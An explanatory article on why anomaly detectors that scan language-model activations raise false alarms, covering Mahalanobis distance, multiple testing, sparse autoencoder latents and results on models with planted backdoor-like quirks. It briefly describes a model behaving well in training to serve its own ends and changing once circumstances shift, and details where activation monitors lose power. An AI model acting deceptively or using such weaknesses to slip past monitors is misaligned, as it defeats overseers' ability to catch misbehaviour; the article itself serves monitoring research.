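# False alarms from scanning high-dimensional model activations for anomalies

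## What is an anomaly in a model's activations, and what is a false alarm?

Anomaly detection on activations is a way of monitoring a neural network. As the network processes an input, a monitor records its activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and raises an alarm if they look unusual compared with those from inputs that people already trust. AI safety researchers study the method because it might catch misbehaviour that nobody has described in advance. Its main statistical weakness is that a modern language model computes hundreds of thousands of activations for every word or so of text, so a few will look unusual on almost any ordinary input.

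### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For a given input, each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is called an activation. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token therefore produces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 numbers in all, and a 500-token prompt produces more than 65 million.

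A neuron is one entry in such a vector. (Some researchers use the word only for entries in the wider vector inside each layer's feed-forward block, which has 14,336 entries in the 8B model.) A neuron usually doesn't stand for one recognisable thing, such as French text or a mention of a weapon. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. On this view, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted mixture of many neurons.

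A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to undo the mixing. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero, which gives a much longer list of numbers. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activation from that list. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original while keeping all but a few entries in the list at zero. Each entry is an SAE latent, a learned feature that is active on some inputs and zero on most. He et al. trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, each with roughly 32,000 or 128,000 latents. At the larger size, the SAEs for the outputs of the 32 layers have over four million latents in total.

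A subspace is any set of directions in activation space that a detector measures. It may be one neuron, one latent, a group of either, or the whole 4,096-dimensional space of a layer. Pairs of neurons alone give about 8.4 million subspaces in a single layer of the 8B model. A scan searches many subspaces for the one in which an input looks most unusual.

### Why look for anomalies inside a model

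Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in November 2022. His running example, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has computed but does not output.) Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. On every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Then a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted pictures stay the same, so checking the output does not reveal the swap. But the usual explanation for those pictures, that the cameras keep picking up light from one stable object, no longer holds, and Christiano hopes this difference shows up in the model's computation.

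Christiano's general version starts with a measurable behaviour of the model, f(x), such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and a trusted dataset on which f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the gap f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes that made f vary on the trusted data, and how much comes from something new. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs, he wants an alarm only when the model processes an input in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is unusual.

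Anomaly detection is appealing because nobody has to specify the misbehaviour in advance. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what form it will take. An anomaly detector needs only examples of good conduct, not the examples of lying that a lie classifier learns from. The method also demands less than full interpretability. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) points out that humans can notice that a mechanism is unusual without understanding it. Christiano thinks the method might also help with a more speculative danger than tampered cameras, in which a model behaves well throughout training because doing so serves its ends. If it stopped once circumstances changed, there would be no earlier examples of the bad behaviour.

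It is not known whether the idea can work in full generality. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. The post's closest thing to a counterexample is the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers that every prime passes. A few composite numbers (the Carmichael numbers) also pass, for a quite different reason, and the test itself cannot separate the two cases. Better tests exist, though mathematicians took a long time to find them. A later overview by an ARC researcher, published by ARC, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the group's plans and describes it as mostly on the back burner. It adds that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

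Experimental work uses a less ambitious definition. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the defender a trained model and a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and defines an anomaly as an output that arises from mechanisms absent from that set. Most detectors of this kind are tested on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an experimenter plants in a model to switch on a chosen behaviour, because the experimenter then knows the right answer for every input. Detectors that work on activations also assume that unusual behaviour shows up as a statistical outlier among the network's internal states, a hypothesis stated in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). They therefore measure statistical unusualness and treat it as a stand-in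 for an unusual mechanism.

### A detector in four steps

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, world capitals and the sentiment of a text. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and followed a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detector had to flag when the model was using the faulty rule, without having been given any Bob prompts beforehand.

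The first step is to collect trusted inputs. Johnston and colleagues used Alice prompts with questions from the easiest quarter and only four of the Alice-like names.

The next step is to model the activations on those inputs. The simplest model consists of the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ at each layer. The covariance matrix records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together.

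The third step turns a new input's activation x into an anomaly score, a single number for how unusual it is. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

which is the distance from the mean of the normal data in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. The adjustment matters a great deal. Take two neurons that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that scores +2 on both lies at a distance of about 2.1, since the two normally rise together. An input with +2 on one and −2 on the other lies at about 8.9, although neither value is remarkable alone. Other scores are possible. With SAE latents, Johnston and colleagues also tried simply counting the latents that fired on a test input and had never fired on the trusted data.

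Finally, the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the choice determines how often the alarm goes off on inputs with nothing wrong with them.

### Error rates, and what AUROC leaves out

The last step is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which is the default assumption that the test may reject, is that the new input is normal, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the trusted data. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the one observed. If 2% of normal inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.02. This does not mean that the input has a 2% probability of being normal, which would depend on how common anomalies are. If the p-values are correct, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less will raise false alarms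 on at most 1% of normal inputs.

An alarm on a normal input is a false alarm, and the share of normal inputs that raise one is the false positive rate. Power is the probability that a real anomaly raises an alarm. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the power.

Research papers often report neither figure and instead give the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Johnston and colleagues compare their detectors this way. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it requires no threshold, but for the same reason it does not determine the false positive rate at any particular threshold.

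Suppose two detectors, A and B, each score 100 normal inputs and 10 anomalies. Detector A gives its five highest scores to normal inputs, the next ten to the anomalies, and the rest to the other 95 normal inputs. Each anomaly scores higher than 95 of the 100 normal inputs, so the AUROC is 0.95. Detector B gives its nine highest scores to anomalies and ranks the tenth anomaly above only 50 of the normal inputs. The anomaly scores higher in 950 of the 1,000 possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, so the AUROC is again 0.95. But B can catch nine of the ten anomalies with no false alarms, while A can't catch any without a false positive rate of at least 5%.

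AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a software change adds ten points to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set before the change may now flag every input.

### Many subspaces, many inputs

So far each input has had one score and one test. Real monitors run many tests because they check many subspaces for each input and many inputs over time. These two kinds of repeated testing are easy to confuse.

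Suppose a scan tests one normal input separately on each of a layer's 4,096 neurons. The null hypothesis of each test is that the input's value on that neuron is ordinary. Since the input is normal, all 4,096 null hypotheses are true, so every rejection is a mistake, and one mistake is enough to set off the alarm. The scan's false positive rate on normal inputs is therefore the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. This rate rises as the scan tests more subspaces, unless the designer makes the tests stricter or sets the threshold for the scan as a whole.

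Suppose the designer has done this properly, so that the scan as a whole has a false positive rate of 1%, and the monitor runs on 100,000 inputs a day. Each input counts as one hypothesis and each alarm as one rejection, however many subspaces the scan covers. An operator could demand a low family-wise error rate over the entire day, but most days would then have to pass without a false alarm, and the threshold needed for that would probably reduce power a lot. Operators can usually tolerate some false alarms as long as they don't overwhelm the reviewers, so the appropriate measure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. At a false discovery rate of 10%, about one alarm in ten is raised on a normal input. This share depends on how rare anomalies are as well as on the false positive rate.

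A scan that corrects for testing many subspaces still accumulates false alarms as it checks more inputs. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per input, it flags about one normal input in a hundred for as long as it runs.

### False alarms and harmless outliers

All these error rates count mistakes about the null hypothesis, which concerns only where the input came from, not whether the model is misbehaving. Suppose the trusted data are all in English and a user writes in Welsh. The activations are unlike the trusted ones, so a good detector should reject the null hypothesis, but the model may just be answering a question in Welsh. Such an input is a harmless outlier, meaning that it is unlike the trusted data but involves no misbehaviour. An alarm on it is statistically correct but has no practical use.

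The experiment by Johnston and colleagues includes harmless outliers by design. Its trusted prompts used easy questions, while its test prompts used questions from the hardest quarter and names absent from the trusted set, so even a test prompt with an honest Alice answer differed from the prompts the detector was fitted to. On one dataset of science questions, this difference was accidentally extreme, with over 99% of correct answers being "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. An alarm on an honest answer to one of these hard questions would count against the detector in the AUROC, which is fair given the detector's purpose, but it would not be a false alarm in the statistical sense because the prompt would be a real outlier.

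False alarms and harmless outliers call for different remedies. Too many false alarms mean that the threshold is wrong for the number of tests, which better statistics can fix. Harmless outliers are anomalous, so no correction to the threshold can eliminate them without removing all the detector's power. Reducing their number takes a broader trusted set, or a score closer to what Christiano had in mind, which depends on how the model handles an input rather than on how unfamiliar the input is. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong often cannot tell whether an alert was a false alarm or a harmless outlier. Because a harmless outlier counts as a true discovery, a monitor can hold its false discovery rate at 10% and still produce a queue of alarms in which none involves misbehaviour.

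## Why does every input look unusual somewhere?

A short calculation shows how likely a scan of a layer's 4,096 neurons is to raise an alarm on a normal input.

### From one check to thousands

Let a be the probability that one check rejects a normal input. The input then passes the check with probability 1 − a. If there are m checks and they are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − a)^m, so the probability of at least one false rejection is

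1 − (1 − a)^m.

At a = 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6% for 10 checks, 50% for 69, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. A stricter level helps, but at a = 0.01%, a scan of 4,096 independent neurons still raises a false alarm on 34% of normal inputs.

A common rule of thumb is to call a value an outlier if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. For a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), this happens 0.27% of the time. The table applies the formula to this rule.

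| Independent dimensions | Chance that a normal input stays within three standard deviations in all of them | Average number of dimensions in which it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.33% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 76.31% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.70% | 2.7 |
| 4,096 | 0.00155% | 11 |

The first three probabilities come from *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a conference tutorial by Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012). They conclude that every object in a high-dimensional distribution is extreme in at least one dimension. That is a slight exaggeration at 1,000 dimensions, but it is almost true at 4,096, the width of a layer in Llama 3.1 8B, where only about one normal input in 64,000 has no neurons outside the limits. A typical input has 11 such neurons in one layer and would have about 350 across all 32 layers.

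The three-standard-deviation rule works even worse for SAE latents than for neurons, because latent activations are far from Gaussian. If a latent equals 1 on 0.1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.03, so it is about 32 standard deviations above its mean every time it fires. Any on-off latent that fires on fewer than 10% of tokens exceeds the three-standard-deviation threshold whenever it fires. If an SAE has 32,000 latents and 50 are active at a time, the average latent fires on only 0.16% of tokens. The rule will therefore flag latents on almost every token, even when the SAE is working as designed.

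### Counting subspaces

A monitor might look for unusual combinations of neuron activations as well as unusual single ones. Zimek and colleagues count 2^d axis-parallel subspaces in a d-dimensional space, because each dimension is either included or left out. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 10^1,233 subspaces, too many to search. Even a search limited to small groups would be large, since the layer has 11 billion triples of neurons and about 10^29 groups of ten.

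Zimek and colleagues use the term data-snooping bias for what follows: given enough subspaces, one can find at least one in which a point appears to be an outlier. The error lies in using the same input twice, first to choose the subspace and then to judge how unusual the input is there. (Their advice, which a later section takes up, is to choose a few subspaces before seeing the input.)

To see how large the bias can get, suppose the 4,096 neurons are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Mahalanobis distance for a group of neurons is then the square root of the sum of their squared values. If a designer picks ten neurons in advance, a normal input typically has a distance of about 3.2, and the distance exceeds 4.8 only 1% of the time. If a scan instead picks the ten neurons with the most extreme values for that input, the distance is about 10.5. Practically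 every normal input gives a similar result, but a reviewer who didn't know about the search would calculate a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁸ and see overwhelming evidence of an anomaly.

Comparing subspaces of different sizes creates a second problem. Zimek and colleagues warn that raw distances are not comparable across such subspaces, and that scores based on them favour larger subspaces unless they are normalised. In the example above, a distance of 4 on a single neuron would occur about once in 16,000 normal inputs. On 16 neurons, a distance of 4 is typical. On 100 neurons it would be unusually small, since the typical distance there is 10. Adding a neuron can never reduce the Mahalanobis distance, so a scan that looks for the largest distance will always select the whole layer.

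Converting each distance into a p-value based on the size of its subspace makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't correct for the number of subspaces searched. The smallest of a billion p-values will be tiny even when each one is correct.

### Every direction at once

If features correspond to directions in activation space, as the superposition hypothesis holds, there is no reason to check only individual neurons and groups of neurons. The monitor could measure the activation along any weighted mixture of neurons. There are infinitely many mixtures, so the formula for m checks no longer applies, but the problem becomes easier to solve exactly.

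Statisticians have long used this kind of search on purpose. *A Measure of Directional Outlyingness* states the principle that a point is outlying if it stands out in at least one direction. *Kernel Outlier Detection* (2025) describes an older score of this type, the Stahel-Donoho outlyingness from the early 1980s, as a point's largest standardised deviation over all possible directions. The score uses the median and a similarly robust measure of spread instead of the mean and standard deviation.

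With the ordinary mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the most extreme deviation has a simple formula. Along a direction u, an input x deviates from the mean by

z(u) = |uᵀ(x − μ)| / √(uᵀΣu)

standard deviations. To find the largest possible value, rescale the space so that the normal data have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlations. In symbols, let w = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ) and v = Σ^(1/2)u. The deviation becomes |vᵀw| / ‖v‖, which is the length of the shadow that w casts on the line through v. A shadow of this kind is never longer than w itself, and it is exactly as long when v points along w. So the maximum is

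‖w‖ = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] = D(x),

the Mahalanobis distance. The direction that attains it is proportional to Σ⁻¹(x − μ). Debruyne, Höppner and colleagues (2017), in *Outlyingness*, describe this identity as well known, and prove that it also holds for a robust version in which suspect data points get less weight.

The two correlated neurons from the previous section illustrate the identity. For the input with +2 on one and −2 on the other, the worst direction is the difference between the two neurons. That difference is 4 here, but its standard deviation is only 0.45 because the neurons normally move together. Dividing 4 by 0.45 gives 8.9, the same as the Mahalanobis distance.

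A detector that computes one Mahalanobis distance for a whole layer is implicitly searching every direction in that layer, because the distance equals the input's largest deviation from the mean along any direction, measured in standard deviations. For Gaussian data, the squared distance is the sum of d squared independent standard Gaussian values, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and has mean d. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical distance is about √4,096 = 64, so an ordinary input lies about 64 standard deviations from the mean along whichever direction makes it look most extreme.

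The deviation is this large because the direction is chosen to fit x. A second, independent normal input has an ordinary Gaussian deviation along the same direction, usually between −2 and 2. Mahalanobis distances also vary little between normal inputs. About 98% of them lie between 62.4 and 65.6, so nearly all the data is in a thin shell with almost nothing near the centre. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports a thin shell of this kind in 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. That result is about the raw lengths of activations, not their Mahalanobis distances, and the models' built-in normalisation probably contributes to it, so it only partly supports the Gaussian picture.

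Real searches often fall between checking each neuron and checking every direction. Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, derives an approximate ceiling for these cases. If a search covers p directions in a d-dimensional space, the largest deviation of a normal input will be at most about

√[d(1 − p^(−2/(d−1)))]

when p and d are large. Directions drawn at random attain the ceiling. With d = 4,096 it gives the following values.

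| Directions searched | Largest deviation of a normal input, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4.1 |
| 1 million | 5.2 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 |
| 10^100 | 21 |
| 2^4,096 (one for each group of neurons) | 55 |
| All | 64 |

A computer that checks directions one at a time can only reach the rows near the top of this table. Reaching the large values would take either far more checks than any computer could run or a method that directly finds the direction in which the input looks most unusual, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

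### Paying for the search

A distance of 64 shouldn't raise an alarm if it is typical of normal inputs. The usual remedy is to compare the squared distance with the chi-squared distribution. In 4,096 dimensions, only 1% of normal inputs have a distance above 65.6, so a designer who wants a 1% false positive rate sets the threshold there.

The chi-squared threshold on a Mahalanobis distance already corrects for multiple testing across every direction the detector could have looked in. It is the same as a correction that the statistician Henry Scheffé devised for comparing the averages of several groups, where an analyst may notice an interesting contrast only after looking at the data. Scheffé's method gives error margins wide enough to hold for all possible contrasts at once, so they remain valid whichever one the analyst picks. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues,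 2013) examines the method for analysts who choose a regression's variables after seeing the results. It defines a constant K such that, with probability 1 − α, the largest standardised error across all linear combinations stays below K. When the variance is known, K is the square root of the 1 − α quantile of a chi-squared distribution, as *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) notes. For d = 4,096 and α = 1%, K is 65.6.

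In small problems, the protection widens intervals only slightly. In a worked example from NIST, the US standards institute, Scheffé's interval for the difference between two group averages runs from 0.95 to 5.49. Tukey's method, which covers only differences between pairs of groups, gives 1.13 to 5.31, so Scheffé's broader guarantee makes the interval about 9% wider. But the extra width grows with dimension. Berk and colleagues show that Scheffé's constant increases like √d, while the constant for d unrelated variables increases only like √(2 log d). They suggest that this gap makes Scheffé's method too conservative in at least some cases.

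Scheffé's threshold is exact for a detector that takes the maximum over all directions, and any lower threshold would produce too many false alarms. It is too conservative for a detector that checks only the 4,096 neurons. If the neurons are independent, that detector needs a threshold of only about 4.7 standard deviations for a 1% false positive rate.

A monitor's power depends heavily on how many neurons it checks and how it combines them. Suppose an anomaly shifts just one neuron, uncorrelated with the rest, and the false positive rate is set at 1%. If the monitor checks only that neuron, a shift of 2.6 standard deviations has an even chance of raising an alarm. If it scans all 4,096 neurons separately, the shift must be about 4.7. If it uses the Mahalanobis distance, the shift must be about 14.6, because a shift of δ adds δ² to a squared distance that averages 4,096 on normal inputs,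 and the alarm threshold is about 4,309.

Anomalies spread across many neurons are easier to detect by distance than by scanning neurons one at a time. An input that is two standard deviations out on every neuron lies at a distance of 128, far over the threshold, although none of its individual values would stand out. Zimek and colleagues ran simulations with an outlier of this type and concluded that such points stand out more clearly as the number of dimensions grows. They argue that high dimensionality is a problem mainly when most dimensions are irrelevant to the anomaly and mask the few that are relevant.

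The threshold of 65.6 also holds only if the designer knows μ and Σ exactly. In practice, the designer estimates them from n trusted inputs, and for Gaussian data the average squared distance of a new normal input rises from d to about dn/(n − d − 2). With 10,000 trusted inputs, the typical distance in 4,096 dimensions is 83 instead of 64, so a threshold of 65.6 would flag nearly every input. Even with 100,000 trusted inputs, it would flag about a third of normal inputs instead of 1%. With fewer inputs than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, as Debruyne and colleagues point out, so the designer must use another estimator or reduce the dimension first.

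### Correlated features

The arithmetic for single neurons assumes that neurons are independent, but they are not. If two neurons always had the same value, checking both would be no different from checking one. Correlation therefore reduces the number of false alarms, but we still need to know by how much.

Geneticists face the same problem when they test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for a link with some trait, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. They summarise the correlation as an effective number of tests, meaning the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk of a false rejection. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives several ways to estimate it from the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of its main directions. One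 formula is

m_eff = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/m).

If the m variables are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, so their variance is 0 and the formula gives m. If the variables are all identical, one eigenvalue is m and the others are 0, so their variance is m and the formula gives 1.

Between these extremes, the estimates can differ widely. For two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, the formula above gives 1.19 tests, while Li and Ji's method gives 2. Their method counts one test for each eigenvalue of at least 1, then adds the fractional parts of all the eigenvalues. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that it was one of two estimators, out of several, that agreed well with simulations. That finding applies to genetic data, and the choice of formula could matter more for activations.

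The threshold isn't very sensitive to the effective number of independent tests. *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits* reports 262,684 correlated tests that amounted to 185,719 effective ones. This 29% reduction raised the required p-value from 1.90 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.69 × 10⁻⁷, which lowered the threshold from about 5.21 to 5.14 standard deviations. Even a larger reduction wouldn't help a neuron scan much. If correlation cut 4,096 tests to 1,024, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would fall from 4.7 to 4.4. If the designer kept the limit of three standard deviations, the scan would have a 1% false positive rate only if its neurons amounted to fewer than four independent tests.

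Published measurements of how correlated activations are in practice seem to conflict. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examined six language models with a width of roughly 5,000 and found that 30 directions accounted for 40–90% of the variability in their activations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has an effective rank of about 90% of the full dimension. In Llama 3.1 8B, that would be around 3,700 dimensions. For the outputs of the attention blocks, which carry information between tokens, the effective rank was about 60% of the full dimension.

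These estimates differ partly because they measure different quantities. A few directions can hold most of the variance while thousands of others each hold a little, and the effective rank used by Wang and colleagues gives those small directions more weight. The inputs also differ. Wang and colleagues used 10 million activation vectors from a general text corpus, whereas the *Functional Subspace* analysis used prompts containing worked examples of a task. Guda used still narrower prompts, which called for a one-token answer, and found that the part of the activation closest to the model's next prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions. Results also vary by model. *DOTResize* (2025) found that in many early layers, Mistral 7B needs far fewer dimensions than Llama 3.1 8B to capture 99% of the variance. So an effective number of tests estimated for one model, layer and set of trusted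 inputs may not hold for another.

When a search covers every direction, correlations between dimensions don't make inputs look less unusual unless some directions have no variance. The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in its own standard deviations, so a direction with very little variance adds as much to the expected squared distance as the direction with the most. The typical distance is the square root of the number of dimensions in which the data vary, however unevenly they do so. Wang and colleagues found that every singular value in the residual stream exceeded 1% of the largest. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along one of the main directions, so the data varied in all 4,096 dimensions, and the typical distance for Gaussian data would still be 64.

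A designer could keep only the 30 directions with the most variance, but the detector would then miss anomalies that appear only in the other directions. A typical normal input would still be 5.5 standard deviations from the mean in its most extreme remaining direction, and a 1% false positive rate would require a threshold of 7.1 standard deviations.

Zhang's formula gives an upper limit on the largest deviation among single neurons. If 4,096 neurons were all mixtures of just 30 underlying variables, that limit would fall only from 4.1 to 3.6. Zhang points out that the true value can be much lower. When every pair of variables has a correlation close to 1, the largest deviation is hardly bigger than that of a single variable, even though the correlation matrix has full rank. But an effective rank of 90% means the correlations are much weaker than that.

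## How do detectors that score whole layers behave?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the designer knows the distribution of normal activations. Real detectors have to estimate it from a limited set of trusted inputs, and the activations often don't follow a bell curve. Either problem can push the false positive rate far above its target, even when the threshold correctly accounts for the number of directions searched.

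### Four ways to score a layer

Computing the Mahalanobis distance requires each neuron's mean activation and a full covariance matrix. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

The diagonal Mahalanobis distance keeps only the 4,096 variances and ignores correlations, which makes it much easier to estimate. It divides each neuron's deviation from its mean by that neuron's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. However, it can't detect when neurons break their usual correlations. In the earlier example of two neurons that normally rise together, (+2, +2) and (+2, −2) both get a diagonal distance of 2.8, whereas their full distances are 2.1 and 8.9.

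The local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted data are around an input with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Let N(x) be the k trusted inputs nearest to x, and let r(o) be the distance from a trusted input o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The local density at x is

ρ(x) = 1 / average of max(‖x − o‖, r(o)) over o in N(x),

and the local outlier factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by ρ(x). A value near 1 is ordinary, and a larger value means that x lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. This helps when the trusted data form separate groups. If half of them are English prose and half are Python code, an input midway between the groups may lie close to the overall mean and have a small Mahalanobis distance, but its local outlier factor will be high.

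The last score is the number of SAE latents that fire on the new input but never fired on the trusted data. Every trusted input scores zero by construction, but a new normal input may score higher. Suppose an SAE has 32,000 latents and each fires independently on 0.16% of inputs. After 1,000 trusted inputs, about a fifth of the latents have never fired, so a normal input activates about 10 new ones. After 10,000 trusted inputs it activates almost none, although a real SAE will have rarer latents that take longer to fire for the first time.

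### Results on models with a planted quirk

Johnston and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer "Alice" prompts correctly and "Bob" prompts by a faulty rule, then tested all four scores on Llama and two of them on Mistral. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.741 on Llama and 0.816 on Mistral, and the local outlier factor had 0.762 and 0.846. On Llama's SAE latents, the diagonal distance had 0.729 and the count of new latents had 0.737.

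Results differ sharply between tasks, which these averages don't show. The table gives the AUROC on Llama when the detector combines an input's scores from several layers.

| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Local outlier factor | New SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
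| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.454 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.496 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.501 |
| Population of a city | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.481 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.455 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.737 |

The detectors are nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on everything else, so an AUROC of 0.741 doesn't describe their performance on any of the ten tasks.

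We can learn little about the detectors from their failures on NLI, Hemisphere and SciQ. Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob prompts differently on those three tasks, so there was no unusual behaviour to find. Without them, the Mahalanobis average rises to 0.857. But the detectors also failed on Population and Sentiment, where Llama had learned the quirk.

Population and SciQ also have a severe label shift. In Population, the answer was "true" for all of the easy Alice questions and none of the hard ones, and SciQ was almost as extreme. An honest "false" on a hard question therefore differs from the trusted examples whichever name is in the prompt. That may be why the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on SciQ, tending to rank honest prompts as more anomalous than Bob prompts. The shift doesn't always ruin detection, though, since the local outlier factor reached 0.987 on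 Population with Mistral.

The choice of score made little difference. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the new-latent count. The scores therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, though they may not flag the same inputs. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. The distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, relative to their overall spread, mattered more. No detector did well when the paper's measure of this separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

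Another kind of detector used attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if someone replaced the output of a particular attention head. This is closer to Christiano's aim of detecting unusual processing rather than unusual activations. One such detector had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did no better than chance. But attribution was less accurate overall, and simply combining the two kinds of detector brought no improvement.

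Johnston and colleagues suspected that the successful detectors may have relied on the names in the prompts. In an earlier version of the datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. When they introduced more names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did worse or no better on every task except modular addition, which supports their suspicion. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance was slightly more accurate on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.750) than on those where they would differ (0.712). A detector that noticed a different mechanism behind the same answer, as Christiano wants, could produce this result, but so could one that responded only to the type of name.

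All of these detectors learned from trusted data alone. Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that had access to the unlabelled test inputs, as an operator might when reviewing a day's traffic in bulk. The best of these looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral.

The paper reports only AUROC, not the alarm rate at any threshold. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 0.541 on Sentiment would mean that it catches about 1.5% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 1%. The actual distributions could give a very different figure.

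### Picking the best layer is a search

Johnston and colleagues list a "best layer" for many detectors alongside the average over layers. Choosing a layer by its test results is another search, which makes a detector look better than it is.

Suppose a detector is useless, with a true AUROC of 0.5 in every layer, and a researcher tests it on 100 anomalies and 100 normal inputs. The measured AUROC would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.041. If 32 layers gave independent results, the best would average 0.585. A researcher who tried ten useless detectors on each layer and reported the best of the 320 results would get about 0.62. Results from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but reporting the maximum still favours the detector.

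The same applies to choosing among detectors. On Llama's Sentiment task, nine detectors trained only on trusted data averaged an AUROC of 0.528 when they combined layers, while the best scored 0.741. That detector may really be better at this task, but confirming it would take new test data.

The paper's captions describe the best AUROC as the highest in any single layer or in all layers combined, but the best layer listed for the Mahalanobis distance on Llama is layer 10 for all ten tasks. On Sentiment, layer 10 scored 0.503, which is below the average layer's 0.532. The researchers seem to have chosen one layer per detector and used it for every task. If so, the search was much smaller than the captions imply.

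Choosing which layer to use separately for each input increases the rate of false alarms. If a monitor checks 32 independent layers, each with a 1% false alarm rate, and raises an alarm when any layer exceeds its threshold, it will flag 27.5% of normal inputs. Choosing one layer in advance need not increase the rate, because the operator can set the threshold for that layer alone.

### Errors of searching and errors of estimation

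Even a detector that uses one layer and one score can raise far too many alarms if the designer sets its threshold on the same inputs used to fit it. Suppose the designer has 2,000 trusted inputs and a layer with 1,000 neurons. The designer estimates the mean and covariance of the layer's activations on those inputs, computes each input's squared Mahalanobis distance, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of the distances exceed it.

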